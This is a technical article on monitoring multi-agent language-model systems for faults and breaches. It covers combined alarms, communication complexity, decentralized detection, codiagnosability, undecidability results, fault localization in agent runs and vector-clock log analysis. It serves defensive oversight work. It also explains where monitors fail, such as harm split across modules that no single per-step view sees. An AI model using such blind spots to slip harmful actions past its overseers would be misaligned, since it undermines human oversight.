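In experiments with teams of language-model agents, published in July 2026, monitors that checked one step at a time missed harm that existed only in the combination of steps. A wider view helped only if it included the representation in which the harm was visible. A large distance for the pooled view means that some detector could succeed, but the one engineers have built may still fail.

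### Combining alarms

Monitoring systems often pass on alarms without the underlying observations. Suppose each service in the two-bit example raises an alarm when it loads version 1, as in the last column of the table. Neither alarm is useful alone, because each sounds in half of the unsafe runs and half of the safe ones. A supervisor who acts on any alarm catches every unsafe run but also stops the half of the safe runs in which both services load version 1. A supervisor who acts only when both alarms sound catches no unsafe runs. But a supervisor who acts when exactly one alarm sounds makes no errors.

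The "any alarm" rule catches every unsafe run here only because each alarm sounds half the time. Few organisations could investigate that many alarms. Suppose each of $k$ modules has a false-alarm rate of at most $a$, and each view has a distance of at most $e$. By the limit on one view, each module raises an alarm in at most a share $a+e$ of unsafe runs. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

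$$\Pr(\text{any alarm} \mid \text{unsafe}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Pr(\text{alarm}_i \mid \text{unsafe}) \le k(a+e)$$

With three modules, a false-alarm rate of 5% each and a distance of 0, the "any alarm" rule detects at most 15% of unsafe runs. If the three alarms are independent, at least one sounds in 14.3% of both safe and unsafe runs, so an alarm gives no evidence that a run is unsafe.

The bound holds however the alarms are correlated, and it covers majority votes and any other rule that acts only when at least one alarm has sounded. Three modules with the same 5% false-alarm rate can catch 90% of unsafe runs only if at least one view has a distance of 0.25 or more. Adding modules raises the bound, which reaches 100% at twenty modules even if no view can distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones. But twenty independent alarms at 5% each would also interrupt 64% of safe runs.

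### Checking whether two logs match

One bit was enough for the two services because each had only one bit to compare. For longer records, computer scientists use *communication complexity*, which Yao introduced in 1979. Two parties each hold an input of $n$ bits and take turns sending messages according to an agreed procedure, called a protocol. The measure is the number of bits they exchange in the worst case. It doesn't count computation, so a lower limit on the number of bits applies however capable the parties are.

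Two modules that each keep a copy of an $n$-bit log must exchange at least $n$ bits to determine, without ever making an error, whether the copies are identical. With fewer bits, there would be fewer than $2^n$ possible conversations, so there would be two different logs, $x$ and $y$, for which the conversation when both modules hold $x$ is the same as when both hold $y$. If one module instead held $x$ and the other held $y$, the same conversation would take place again, because each module's messages depend only on its own log and the conversation so far. The modules would then wrongly conclude that their logs are identical.

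Allowing a small chance of error greatly reduces how much the modules must communicate. The modules use shared coin tosses to choose a random set of positions in the log. Each counts the 1s in those positions in its own copy, and one sends the other a single bit indicating whether its count is odd. The results always match if the logs are identical, and differ with probability one half if the logs differ anywhere. After twenty rounds with fresh coins, the chance of missing a difference is below one in a million, and the modules have exchanged about twenty bits, whatever the length of the log. These bits are a simple *hash*, a short fingerprint of a long record. The logs must be fixed before the coins are tossed, because someone who knew the chosen positions in advance could alter a log without changing the fingerprint.

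If the modules toss their coins separately, the number of bits they must exchange rises to the order of $\log n$, and *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) notes that no protocol can do better. That is still very few bits, since the base-2 logarithm of a billion is about 30.

### Checking whether two lists share an item

Matching logs are useful evidence against tampering, but checking the company's rule is a different problem. Suppose the office has a catalogue of $n$ documents, and every draft carries the number of the document it came from. The reader has a list of confidential documents, and the sender has a list of documents that went to outsiders. A breach has occurred if the two lists share an item. Computer scientists call this problem *set disjointness*.

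A protocol that never errs needs at least $n$ bits. Pairing each possible list $S$ with the list of everything not in $S$ gives $2^n$ safe pairs. Suppose the pairs for two different lists $S$ and $T$ produced the same conversation. Then the same conversation would also occur when the first module holds $S$ and the second holds everything not in $T$, and when the first holds $T$ and the second holds everything not in $S$. In at least one of these mixed pairs the modules share an item, so the protocol would miss a breach. Each of the $2^n$ safe pairs therefore needs a different conversation, which requires at least $n$ bits.

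Randomness does not solve the problem this time. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved in 1992 that the communication required remains proportional to $n$ in the worst case even if the protocol may err with a fixed probability, such as one third, and Razborov gave a simpler proof in the same year. University of Waterloo's *Set Disjointness* points out that, apart from a constant factor, the reader can do no better than send its whole list. Comparing fingerprints of whole lists shows whether the lists differ, which is enough for the equality test, but not whether they share a document, because two lists can differ in almost every entry and still have one in common.

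The worst case is manageable for an office, since a list that marks each of a million documents as confidential or not takes a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. The limit becomes a practical problem when the records cover every intermediate value in a large system, or when the two parties refuse to reveal their lists. Cryptographic methods for comparing lists privately can hide the items, but they cannot reduce the number of bits below the limit.

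### Why short lists are cheaper

The worst case requires lists whose length grows with the catalogue. If only 50 documents went to outsiders, the sender can simply name them. Each number in a catalogue of a million takes about 20 bits, so the message has 1,000 bits. Håstad and Wigderson (2007), in *The Randomized Communication Complexity of Set Disjointness*, show that when both lists have $m$ items, the cost can fall to the order of $m$ bits, regardless of the size of the catalogue. Their protocol works as follows:

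1. Shared coin tosses generate a long sequence of random sets of documents. Each document has an even chance of being in each set.
2. The module with the shorter list finds an early set that contains its whole list, and sends that set's position in the sequence.
3. The other module deletes every document outside the set from its own list, and reports how many remain.
4. The modules repeat these steps with the shortened lists. When both lists are very short, a simpler test of the same kind finishes the job.
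5. If no early set fits, or if more than three quarters of a list survives a round, they report that the lists share an item.

A random set contains a given list of three documents with probability one in eight, so the first suitable set is usually among the first few dozen, and its position takes only a few bits to send. In general, the number of bits is proportional to the length of the list. The other module then drops its documents that fall outside the set, which is about half of them if the lists have nothing in common. It never drops a shared document, because every chosen set contains it. The lists shrink by a constant factor in each round, so the later rounds add little to the number of bits sent in the first.

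This protocol's errors suit an audit because they are all false alarms, in which the verdict is "something shared" but the lists have no document in common. The protocol cannot miss a breach that the lists contain, because it returns "nothing shared" only when the modules have found a set that contains one remaining list and excludes the other. An auditor will usually also want to know which document leaked. Håstad and Wigderson show that certainty about a shared item requires on the order of $\log n$ extra bits, roughly the number needed to name the document.

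Checking long lists for overlap can also take little communication if the lists are statistically independent. Suppose both lists are random selections from a million documents. If each has many more than 1,000 items, they almost certainly overlap, and the modules can report this without comparing them. If each has fewer, the lists are short enough for a protocol that uses little communication. More generally, Hunter and colleagues give a short proof that independent lists need only on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ bits for a fixed error rate. *Correlation in Hard Distributions in Communication Complexity* (Bottesch, Gavinsky and Klauck, 2015) had already shown that if one list carries $I$ bits of information about the other, the modules must exchange on the order of $\sqrt{n(I+1)}$ bits, which approaches $n$ when $I$ does.

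An auditor should be careful with the lower figure, because in a working mail system the sender avoids confidential documents, so the two lists are not independent. These results also average errors over typical runs. A protocol that exchanges no information and always reports "safe" is wrong only as often as breaches occur, so the average is of little use unless the permitted error rate is well below the breach rate.

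### Sending short reports to a fusion centre

Some audits can tolerate errors but have room for only a very short report from each module. *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* (Chamberland and Veeravalli, 2007) uses the term *decentralised detection* for problems in which local sensors process their observations and send the results to a *fusion centre*, which makes the final decision. Engineers choose the rule for each module's message and the centre's decision rule together, to minimise the expected loss from wrong verdicts. In the basic version, each module sends only one report, so the design does not consider delay in detecting faults that develop over time.

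Tenney and Sandell's *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (1981) began this line of research. Tsitsiklis's *Decentralized Detection* credits them with the central result, which others extended to more sensors and longer messages. The result assumes that the modules' observations are independent of one another among safe runs and, separately, among unsafe runs. Each module then needs only the *likelihood ratio* of its observation, $Q(o)/P(o)$, which is how many times more probable the observation is in an unsafe run than in a safe one. The best one-bit message indicates whether this ratio is above a threshold.

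If all the modules use the same rule, the centre only has to count alarms. Suppose three modules each raise an alarm in 80% of unsafe runs and 20% of safe runs. If half of all runs are unsafe, acting on two or more alarms gives the right verdict 89.6% of the time. If only one run in a hundred is unsafe, the odds of a breach start at 1 to 99, and each alarm multiplies them by 4. Three alarms bring them to 64 to 99, a probability of 39%, so a centre that minimised the number of wrong verdicts would never report a breach. The company must either give a missed breach more weight than a false alarm, or set an acceptable false-alarm rate and maximise detection within it. Tsitsiklis analyses both approaches.

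Tsitsiklis also warns against treating a module's message as its own verdict on the run, because the messages that help the centre most may be "very poor when viewed as local decisions". Even identical modules can do better with different rules. In an example from Tenney and Sandell, two sensors incur an enormous penalty if both are wrong, so they should use different thresholds to make their messages differ in nearly every case. Numerical experiments suggest that identical rules often perform nearly as well as different ones in ordinary problems, and *Decentralized Detection with Many Sensors* (2025) examines when identical rules are optimal.

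The independence assumption fails in the mail example because safe runs never combine a confidential document with an outside recipient, although each occurs separately. The likelihood ratio is 99/19 for the reader's "confidential" and 99/4 for the sender's "outsider". A centre that multiplied the two ratios as if the views were independent would put the probability of a breach at 57%, although the two reports together make a breach certain. In the two-service example, the ratio is always 1, whatever version a service has loaded. If each service reported its ratio as a suspicion score, the centre would receive the same two scores in every run and learn nothing from them, but it could tell from the raw bits whether the run was safe.

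Modules with overlapping views may do better by reporting complementary details. Tsitsiklis describes two sensors that both receive the same number from 1 to 4, where higher numbers are stronger evidence of a fault. If one reports whether the number is in {1, 2} and the other whether it is in {1, 3}, the centre can reconstruct the number from two bits. If each instead reports only whether the number is above a threshold of its own, the centre can distinguish at most three cases. Similarly, two auditors who read the same log may be more useful if they answer different questions about it than if both rate how suspicious it looks.

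Finding the best questions is hard in general. Without the independence assumption, deciding whether any set of rules can keep the error rate below a given level is NP-complete, even for two modules that send one bit each. No known method solves every such problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Engineers can make the search manageable by considering only threshold rules, but these may discard details that would have exposed the fault.

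## Detecting a fault from separate event streams

The detection methods described so far take one report from each module after the run ends. But some faults leave no trace when they occur and only later change what the system does, so an observer who keeps watching may eventually detect them. Control engineers study such faults in *discrete-event systems*, whose runs are sequences of separate events.

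### Events and projections

The usual model is a *finite automaton*. It has a finite number of states and specifies which events can occur in each state and which state each event leads to. A possible run is any sequence of events that the automaton allows. A fault is an event, or a pattern of events, that no sensor registers directly.

Each observer, or *site*, sees only some kinds of event. Its view of a run is a *projection*, which erases every event the site cannot see and keeps the rest in order. *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems* (Tripakis and Rudie, 2021) gives the example of a site that sees only $a$, so its view of the run $abbab$ is $aa$. The site cannot tell how many events the projection erased, or where.

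Some models give the observer more information. In Bollig's lecture notes, a site registers every step, and a step with nothing visible appears as a blank. This can make an otherwise undetectable fault detectable. Suppose a system emits a signal at every step except one, where an error occurs instead. A site that registers blanks detects the error immediately, but if the site's projection erases the error, it receives an unbroken sequence of signals whether or not the error occurred.

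### Diagnosability and codiagnosability

Sampath and colleagues defined diagnosability in 1995. Let $L$ be the set of possible runs up to any moment, and $P$ the projection for an observer with the pooled view. Let $s$ be a run that ends with a fault, and $t$ a continuation of it. The system is diagnosable if

$$\exists N\;\forall s,t:\quad |t|\ge N \;\Rightarrow\; \forall w\in L:\; P(w)=P(st)\Rightarrow w \text{ contains a fault}$$

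In words, there is a fixed number $N$ such that, once $N$ events have followed a fault, every run that looks the same to the observer also contains a fault. The observer can then report a fault without risking a false alarm.

Debouk, Lafortune and Teneketzis extended the idea to several sites in 2000, and Qiu and Kumar gave codiagnosability its standard form in 2006. Each site $i$ has its own projection $P_i$, and the sites do not communicate:

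$$\exists N\;\forall s,t:\quad |t|\ge N \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall w\in L:\; P_i(w)=P_i(st)\Rightarrow w \text{ contains a fault}$$

Because "there is a site $i$" comes after "for every $s$ and $t$", different sites may detect different faults. Bollig writes the same requirement as a statement about knowledge, where $e$ is the fault and $D$ the permitted delay:

$$\mathsf{G}\Big(e \to \mathsf{X}^D \bigvee_{a} \mathsf{K}_a\, \mathsf{P}\, e\Big)$$

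Here $\mathsf{G}$ means "at every moment", $\mathsf{X}^D$ means "$D$ steps later", $\mathsf{K}_a$ means "observer $a$ knows that", and $\mathsf{P}$ means "at some time up to now". The large $\bigvee$ means that at least one observer knows this.

Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* that a formula of this kind holds exactly when engineers can build working alarms. If the formula holds, each site can sound its alarm whenever it knows that a fault has occurred. No alarm is false, and an alarm never needs to stop, because a site that remembers its whole view cannot lose this knowledge. Conversely, assume that the sites' alarms are never false and that at least one always sounds within $D$ steps of a fault. When a site's alarm sounds, every run that looks the same to that site must contain a fault, or the alarm would be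 false in one of them, so the site knows that a fault has occurred.

### The mail system as a stream of jobs

In the mail example, suppose each job has two events. First the reader fetches a document, which is confidential ($c$) or ordinary ($o$). Then the sender mails the draft outside the company ($x$) or inside it ($n$). The reader sees only $c$ and $o$, and the sender sees only $x$ and $n$. The fault is the job $cx$.

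An observer with the pooled view sees $c$ followed directly by $x$ and detects the breach without delay, so the fault is diagnosable. To show that it is not codiagnosable, we need only one faulty run that looks safe from both sites, however long the run continues.

| | First job | Every later job | What the site sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual run | $cx$ | $on$ | |
| Fault-free run that matches it for the reader | $cn$ | $on$ | $c, o, o, o, \dots$ |
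| Fault-free run that matches it for the sender | $ox$ | $on$ | $x, n, n, n, \dots$ |

Other continuations do not let the reader or the sender detect the fault alone either, because changing every $x$ in a run to $n$ produces a fault-free run that looks the same to the reader, and changing every $c$ to $o$ produces one that looks the same to the sender.

Adding one visible event, the delivery receipt suggested in the first section, makes the fault detectable. Suppose the mail server sends the reader this receipt, $r$, after each outside delivery and before the reader fetches the next document. After a breach, the reader sees $c$ followed directly by $r$, which never happens in a fault-free run. The fault is therefore codiagnosable with a delay of one event, although the sender observes nothing new.

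The repair fails if the receipt can arrive one job late. The faulty run $cx\,on\,r$ and the fault-free run $cn\,ox\,r$ then both look like $c, o, r$ to the reader, so the system is no longer codiagnosable. A receipt that names the document would remove the ambiguity.

In the repaired system, one site detects every fault, but codiagnosability does not require this. *Decentralized Failure Diagnosis of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, gives an example in which a fault can occur in two ways. One eventually produces a signal that only the first site sees, and the other produces a signal that only the second site sees, so neither site could detect every fault alone. The signals arrive at random, so the delay has no fixed limit. Liu and colleagues therefore use a weaker definition, which requires only that the probability of a missed fault shrinks towards zero. In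 their example, this probability is $0.8^n$ or $0.7^n$ after $n$ events, depending on how the fault occurred. After 20 events, it is about 1.2% or 0.08%.

### Searching for matching runs

An engineer with an automaton for the system can test codiagnosability before anyone runs it. The test searches for a faulty run that some fault-free run matches at each site, as in the table above:

1. Make one copy of the automaton for the actual run, which may contain a fault, and one fault-free copy for each site. Put all the copies in the starting state.
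2. Let the copy for the actual run take any event that the automaton allows. If site $i$ sees the event, site $i$'s copy must take the same event at the same time.
3. Let each site's copy take events that its site cannot see whenever it likes.
4. Look for a loop, a sequence of moves that brings every copy back to the state it was in, where the actual run already contains a fault and takes at least one event in the loop.

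If there is such a loop, the system can repeat it forever while each site's observations remain consistent with a fault-free run, so the fault is not codiagnosable. If there is no such loop, some site always detects the fault, and the finite number of combinations limits the delay.

For the mail system without receipts, the automaton has three states before a breach (ready, confidential document fetched, ordinary document fetched) and the same three after one. The search follows $cx$ in the actual run, $cn$ in the reader's copy and $ox$ in the sender's copy. All three copies are then ready for another job, and the actual run contains a breach. Running the job $on$ in all three copies returns them to this combination, which completes the loop.

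The number of combinations is at most $q^{m+1}$ for $q$ states and $m$ sites. The mail system has only $6 \times 3 \times 3 = 54$, since the fault-free copies need three states each. A system with 100 states has up to a million combinations with two sites and up to $10^{22}$ with ten. *The Complexity of Codiagnosability for Discrete Event and Timed Systems* (Cassez, 2010) proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the number of sites is not fixed. It can therefore be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but every known algorithm can take exponential time. With a single site, it can be solved in polynomial time. *A unified method to decentralized state inference and fault diagnosis/prediction* (Zhang, 2020) points out that an algorithm its designers had described as polynomial is exponential. The exponential growth comes from the number of sites, so the test remains practical for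 a detailed model with two or three sites.

Most versions of the test assume that the system never stops and never goes through an endless series of invisible events. But an AI agent's task usually ends, and the definition only covers runs that continue for $N$ events after the fault. If every run ends immediately after a breach, the system satisfies the definition even though nobody detects the breach. Some engineers avoid this by letting a stopped system repeat an invisible event forever, but Zhang shows that this change can alter the verdict. Zhang's own method needs neither of the two usual assumptions.

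Once a system passes the test, each site still needs a program that watches its events. The program can keep a list of the states the system might be in, update it after each visible event, and raise an alarm when every state on the list follows a fault. Engineers can work out all the possible lists beforehand, but there may be exponentially many. *Decentralized Diagnosis*, a documentation page for the libFAUDES library, describes one function that tests codiagnosability and another that builds the program for each site.

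### Detecting faults and certifying their absence

An auditor may want to certify that no fault has occurred, as well as detect faults. Bollig calls a system negatively diagnosable if, during any fault-free run, the observer always knows that no fault had occurred by $D$ steps earlier. With one observer, this is equivalent to detecting every fault within $D$ steps, because if a faulty run and a fault-free run look the same, the observer can neither detect the fault in the first nor certify the second.

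With several observers, the two abilities come apart. Detection fails if one *faulty* run has a fault-free match at each site, while certification fails if one *fault-free* run has a faulty match at each site. The matching runs can differ from site to site, so one kind of failure does not imply the other. Bollig gives two small examples, which might look like this in an office with two inboxes:

- After a fault, a warning goes to one of the two inboxes. Whoever receives it knows about the fault, so someone always detects it. But as long as neither inbox has a warning, the owner of each must allow for a warning in the other, and nobody can certify that there has been no fault.
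- At the start of a run, an approval goes to one of the two inboxes if all is well, and to neither if there is a fault. Whoever receives the approval can certify the run. After a fault, both inboxes are empty, but each owner must allow for an approval in the other, so nobody detects the fault.

For a single job, the mail system is like the second example. If the job is safe, at least one site can certify it, but neither site can detect a breach. Over several jobs, there may be no site that can certify the whole run. In the safe run $cn\,ox$, for example, the reader cannot rule out a breach in the first job, and the sender cannot rule one out in the second. Each job still has a site that can certify it, so a company that wants a certificate for the whole run should collect one certificate per job.

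Tripakis and Rudie combine the two requirements in a condition called *at least one can tell*. Each site answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" at the end of a run. Every "yes" or "no" must be correct, and at least one site must give one of these answers in every run. They prove that an algorithm can check this condition for any finite automaton, and that when it holds, the sites can produce their answers using programs with a fixed amount of memory.

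### Using one site's certainty to settle another's doubt

Codiagnosability requires one site to be certain without help. Kumar and Takai developed *inference-based* protocols, in which a site also considers what the other sites would know in each case it cannot rule out. *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* (Yin, 2026) traces these protocols to earlier ones with conditional decisions, such as "disable if nobody enables". Later versions allow several levels of inference, so one site's report can depend on another site's conditional report.

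One level is enough for a single mail job. Suppose the reader has fetched a confidential document. If the recipient was a colleague, the sender can establish that the job was safe. The reader can therefore report "breach, unless another site establishes that the job was safe". The sender can issue the same conditional report when the recipient is an outsider.

| Job | Reader's report | Sender's report | Conclusion |
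|---|---|---|---|
| $on$ | safe | safe | safe |
| $ox$ | safe | breach, unless another site is certain | safe |
| $cn$ | breach, unless another site is certain | safe | safe |
| $cx$ | breach, unless another site is certain | breach, unless another site is certain | breach |

In the first section, a supervisor deduced a breach from two "unknown" verdicts by consulting the table of possible runs. With conditional reports, the sites do this reasoning before they report, so the coordinator only has to check whether any site has given a definite verdict.

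The method fails if the sites wait too long to report. Suppose they report once after two jobs, when the reader has recorded one confidential document and the sender one outside recipient. There was a breach only if both belonged to the same job. Neither site can tell whether they did, and further levels of inference don't help because the other site is equally uncertain in both cases. The two services whose policy versions had to match had a similar problem.

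In another kind of protocol, each site sends the coordinator the set of states that the system might be in, and the coordinator keeps only the states that appear in every set. Takai and Yamamoto examine two such architectures for fault diagnosis. They find that these cannot be ranked against inference-based protocols, because each kind can diagnose faults in some systems where the other cannot.

How much the lists reveal depends on how detailed the automaton is. Suppose both sites report at the end of a mail job, and the automaton has a separate final state for each kind of job. After a breach, the reader lists $cn$ and $cx$, the sender lists $ox$ and $cx$, and only $cx$ is on both lists. The six-state automaton has only two states for a finished job, "ready" and "ready after a breach". Each site would list both states, so the coordinator could not rule out either. Engineers who simplify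 a model to make it easier to check may therefore remove the distinctions that the coordinator needs.

### Questions that no algorithm can answer

A system has *joint observability* if a coordinator that receives every site's complete event sequence after the run can always tell whether a fault occurred. This requires that no faulty run looks the same as a fault-free run at every site. In *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, Tripakis (2001) proves that an algorithm can check this property when there is one site, but that with two or more sites the problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every finite automaton.

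The search used for codiagnosability does not work for joint observability, even though the coordinator has more information than any single site. For codiagnosability, each fault-free copy has to match the actual run at only one site, so the two can advance together. For joint observability, a single fault-free run has to match the actual run at all the sites. The two runs may order events from different sites differently, so one run can be thousands of events ahead at the first site and thousands behind at the second. The search would have to remember this backlog, which can grow without limit.

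A related example from Tripakis and Rudie shows why the coordinator may need unlimited memory. Good runs repeat $ab$, and bad runs have extra $b$s at the end. One site observes only the $a$s and the other only the $b$s. A coordinator with both sequences can compare the two totals, but neither site can do so alone. After the bad run $abb$, the first site has observed one $a$, as it would after the good run $ab$, and the second has observed two $b$s, as it would after the good run $abab$.

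Sengupta and Tripakis (2002), in *Decentralized diagnosability of regular languages is undecidable*, extend the result to fault diagnosis within a bounded delay by sites that can communicate. Sengupta (1999), in *Diagnosis and Communication in Distributed Systems*, describes systems in which a central observer could diagnose every fault, but no scheme for sending messages between the sites would give them the same information. Separate event sequences can lose information such as the order of events at different sites.

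Yin proves that the problem remains undecidable even if each of two sites sends only one bit at a time. The coordinator declares a fault when the bits differ, which is the rule that worked for the two services. The question is whether the sites have any rules for choosing their bits that always lead to the right verdict. Yin's proof uses a problem about rewriting words that mathematicians already knew to be undecidable. Given a list of permitted replacements, such as $ab$ for $ba$, can someone turn the word $\alpha$ into the word $\beta$? Yin constructs a system with three kinds of run:

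- Both sites see the same word, and there is no fault. The sites must send equal bits, so each word has a single bit that both sites use for it.
- The first site sees a word, the second sees the result of one permitted replacement, and there is no fault. The bit must therefore stay the same after each replacement.
- The first site sees $\alpha$, the second sees $\beta$, and there is a fault. The bits for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must therefore differ.

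Suitable rules exist exactly when no series of replacements leads from $\alpha$ to $\beta$. An algorithm that could always tell whether they exist would also solve the rewriting problem, which no algorithm can do. This argument does not apply if the coordinator declares a fault whenever at least one site raises an alarm. Yin notes that an algorithm can then tell whether suitable rules exist in time polynomial in the number of states and exponential in the number of sites. Codiagnosability uses this simpler rule, so engineers can check it.

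These results rule out a general test, but an auditor may still be able to settle the question for a particular system. If every run must end within 50 events, for example, there are only finitely many runs, and a program can in principle compare them all. Many AI agents have such a limit, although they may have far too many possible runs to compare in practice.

### Systems built from many modules

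Even the single-observer test takes a lot of computation when a system combines several modules, because their numbers of states multiply. In *Active Prognosis and Diagnosis of Modular Discrete-Event Systems*, Hu, Miao and colleagues (2025) try to avoid building the combined automaton. They also go beyond testing to *active diagnosis*, in which a *supervisor* (a control program) prevents certain events so that faults become detectable in the behaviour that remains. In the mail example, a supervisor could stop the reader from fetching another document until the receipt for the last outside delivery had arrived, which would rule out the late receipts that made breaches ambiguous.

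Hu and colleagues note that local supervisors are generally not enough, because diagnosability is a property of the whole system. They therefore set a stricter condition for each module, which they can calculate from the module's own automaton. If every module meets its condition, the combined system is diagnosable. As in assume-guarantee reasoning, local checks establish a property of the whole because engineers chose the local conditions to do so. The method has three limits for an audit. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that fails them may still be diagnosable. If two modules take part in the same event and one can observe it, the other must be able to observe it too. Finally, the method ensures diagnosability only for an observer with the pooled view, so any single site may be unable to detect the fault.

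### Estimating faults in language-model agents

Nobody has an exact automaton for a language model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, replace it with a statistical model fitted to recorded runs. They borrow from manufacturing, where engineers use a method called Stream of Variation to trace how an error at one station affects later ones. AgentSoV divides a run into stages, such as retrieval, reasoning and final answer, and describes stage $k$ with two equations:

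$$x_k = F_k x_{k-1} + H_k z_k + B_k u_k + w_k \qquad\qquad y_k = C_k x_k + v_k$$

The hidden state $x_k$ is a short list of numbers that represents how the run is going. It depends on the previous state, the new input $u_k$ and a possible fault $z_k$. The measurement $y_k$ comes from something visible, such as the text of an agent's answer. The matrices $F_k$, $B_k$, $H_k$ and $C_k$ determine how strongly each quantity affects the next. The terms $w_k$ and $v_k$ are random noise.

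A fault at stage $k$ changes the measurement at a later stage $\ell$ by $C_\ell F_\ell \cdots F_{k+1} H_k z_k$. Zhang and colleagues call the matrix in front of $z_k$ the fault's *signature*. They fit the model to fault-free runs, then compare its prediction errors with the signatures of the possible faults. They also use the signatures to choose which outputs to monitor when monitoring them all would cost too much.

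Their illustrative matrices show how the choice of output affects whether two faults can be told apart. A retrieval fault of size 1 at the first stage changes the retrieval, reasoning and verification parts of the next state by 0.9, 0.45 and 0.32. A reasoning fault of size 0.45 at the second stage changes only the reasoning part, also by 0.45. An observer who measures only the reasoning part at the second stage cannot distinguish these faults, but one who also measures the retrieval part can.

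Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three collections of agent runs: BFCL, where tools are used one after another; Magentic-One, where one agent directs the others; and AEGIS, where information flows through a network of agents. The figures for BFCL and Magentic-One are the share of runs in which the method identified the exact faulty step. In AEGIS, several agents can be at fault, so the figures are the share of runs in which the method identified exactly the right set of agents.

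| Runs | Random guess | Best of three GPT-5.5 prompts | AgentSoV without links between stages | AgentSoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 11.7% | 16.5% | 27.6% | 37.5% |
| Magentic-One | 13.6% | 31.5% | 35.9% | 39.3% |
| AEGIS | 9.0% | 16.5% | 46.7% | 46.8% |

AgentSoV did better than the prompts in all three cases. It was also faster on BFCL, taking about 0.02 seconds per run compared with 2.7 seconds or more for GPT-5.5. However, it missed the exact step in more than 60% of the runs in the first two collections. The fourth column gives the results with $F$ set to zero, which removes the influence of each stage on the next. This influence clearly matters on BFCL. On Magentic-One the difference is about the size of the variation between repeated trials, and on AEGIS there is almost none, although Zhang and colleagues credit the AEGIS result to their modelling of how faults spread between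 agents.

The task is also easier than the one codiagnosability describes, because every run contains a fault and a central analyst can read outputs from many stages. The scores measure how well a method locates that fault. They do not measure how often the method would raise a false alarm in a safe run, or whether any single agent's output would be enough to detect the fault.

### What is lost without an exact model

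An extra view never hurts an observer with an exact model, who can always ignore it, but it can make a fitted model less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues hid the outputs of two of the agents in AEGIS, the method's accuracy improved. On Magentic-One, monitoring 10% of the stages worked as well as monitoring all of them. The model is linear and people choose the stages by hand, so an additional measurement may add more error than information.

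The guarantee against false alarms also depends on the list of possible runs. In the repaired mail system, the reader raises an alarm when a receipt follows a confidential document. This alarm may be false if the mail server sometimes sends a receipt for an internal delivery and the engineers left this out of the automaton. If the server sometimes loses a receipt, the reader may miss a breach even though the system passed the test.

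The automaton can safely include runs that the real system cannot produce, as long as it also includes every run the system can produce. If the fault is codiagnosable in the automaton, it is also codiagnosable in the real system, because removing runs cannot create new matches. The secrecy properties discussed earlier are different, because removing runs can make them fail. When checking codiagnosability, engineers can therefore treat a language model as a module that might produce any output, and still prove that the system is codiagnosable if the events that reveal the fault come from ordinary programs. In the mail system, the proof holds whatever the writer does to the text, because neither the reader's label nor the server's receipt depends on the text.

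More systems fail the test when the model allows for more possible behaviours. If the automaton allows the server to lose receipts, the reader cannot distinguish a breach without a receipt from a safe internal delivery, and the fault is no longer codiagnosable. The engineers could have the server send each receipt three times before the reader fetches another document. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of being lost, the reader would miss an average of one breach in a million. This is the kind of probabilistic guarantee that Liu and colleagues define, and it depends on the 1% estimate being accurate and the losses being independent.

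## Reconstructing one run from separate logs

After a run has ended, an auditor can often collect every module's log. Each log lists one module's events in order, but none shows the order of events across modules, and some rules depend on that. Suppose the company adds a second rule to the mail system: the sender must not have a connection to an outside server open while the reader has a confidential document open, because an intruder on the connection might reach the document. The reader's log records the opening and closing of the document, and the sender's log records the same events for the connection. To apply the rule, the auditor has to work out whether the two periods overlapped.

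### Why timestamps are not enough

Every machine has its own clock, and clocks run at slightly different speeds. An error of ten parts per million, which is ordinary for the quartz crystal in a computer, adds up to almost a second a day. Machines correct their clocks by querying a time server, but the reply is out of date when it arrives, and the machine can't measure how much of the delay came before the server read its clock and how much came after. If the exchange takes 100 milliseconds, the correction can be wrong by up to 50 milliseconds.

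Suppose the reader's log shows the document closing at 10:00:02 and the sender's log shows the connection opening at 10:00:04. If each clock may be wrong by two seconds, either event may have come first. If no clock is wrong by more than $e$, timestamps settle the order of two events only when they differ by more than $2e$. A clock error is sometimes visible in the logs, for example when a draft seems to arrive before the writer sent it. But if no message connects two events, the error can't be detected from the logs.

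### The happened-before order

Lamport proposed in 1978 to leave the clocks aside and use only what the messages show. In his definition, event $a$ *happened before* event $b$, written $a \to b$, in any of these cases:

- $a$ and $b$ belong to the same module, and $a$ comes first in its log;
- $a$ is the sending of a message, and $b$ is its receipt;
- there is an event $c$ with $a \to c$ and $c \to b$.

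Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other, meaning the messages do not determine their order. The relation $a \to b$ shows that information from $a$ could have reached $b$, but not that $a$ caused $b$.

In 1988 Fidge and Mattern independently described *vector clocks*, which let an auditor read this relation directly from the logs. Each module keeps a list of counts, one for every module in the system, and all counts start at 0:

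1. At each of its own events, a module adds one to its own count.
2. When it sends a message, it attaches the updated list.
3. When it receives a message, it raises each of its counts to the attached value if that is larger, and then adds one to its own.

Let $V(a)$ be the module's list just after event $a$. Then

$$a \to b \iff V(a) \le V(b) \text{ in every position, and } V(a) \ne V(b)$$

In the table, one mail job produces eight events. The sender opens its outside connection without waiting for the draft. The counts are in the order reader, writer, sender.

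| Event | What happens | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | reader opens a confidential document | (1, 0, 0) |
| $r_2$ | reader sends the text to the writer | (2, 0, 0) |
| $r_3$ | reader closes the document | (3, 0, 0) |
| $w_1$ | writer receives the text | (2, 1, 0) |
| $w_2$ | writer sends a draft to the sender | (2, 2, 0) |
| $s_1$ | sender opens an outside connection | (0, 0, 1) |
| $s_2$ | sender receives the draft | (2, 2, 2) |
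| $s_3$ | sender closes the connection | (2, 2, 3) |

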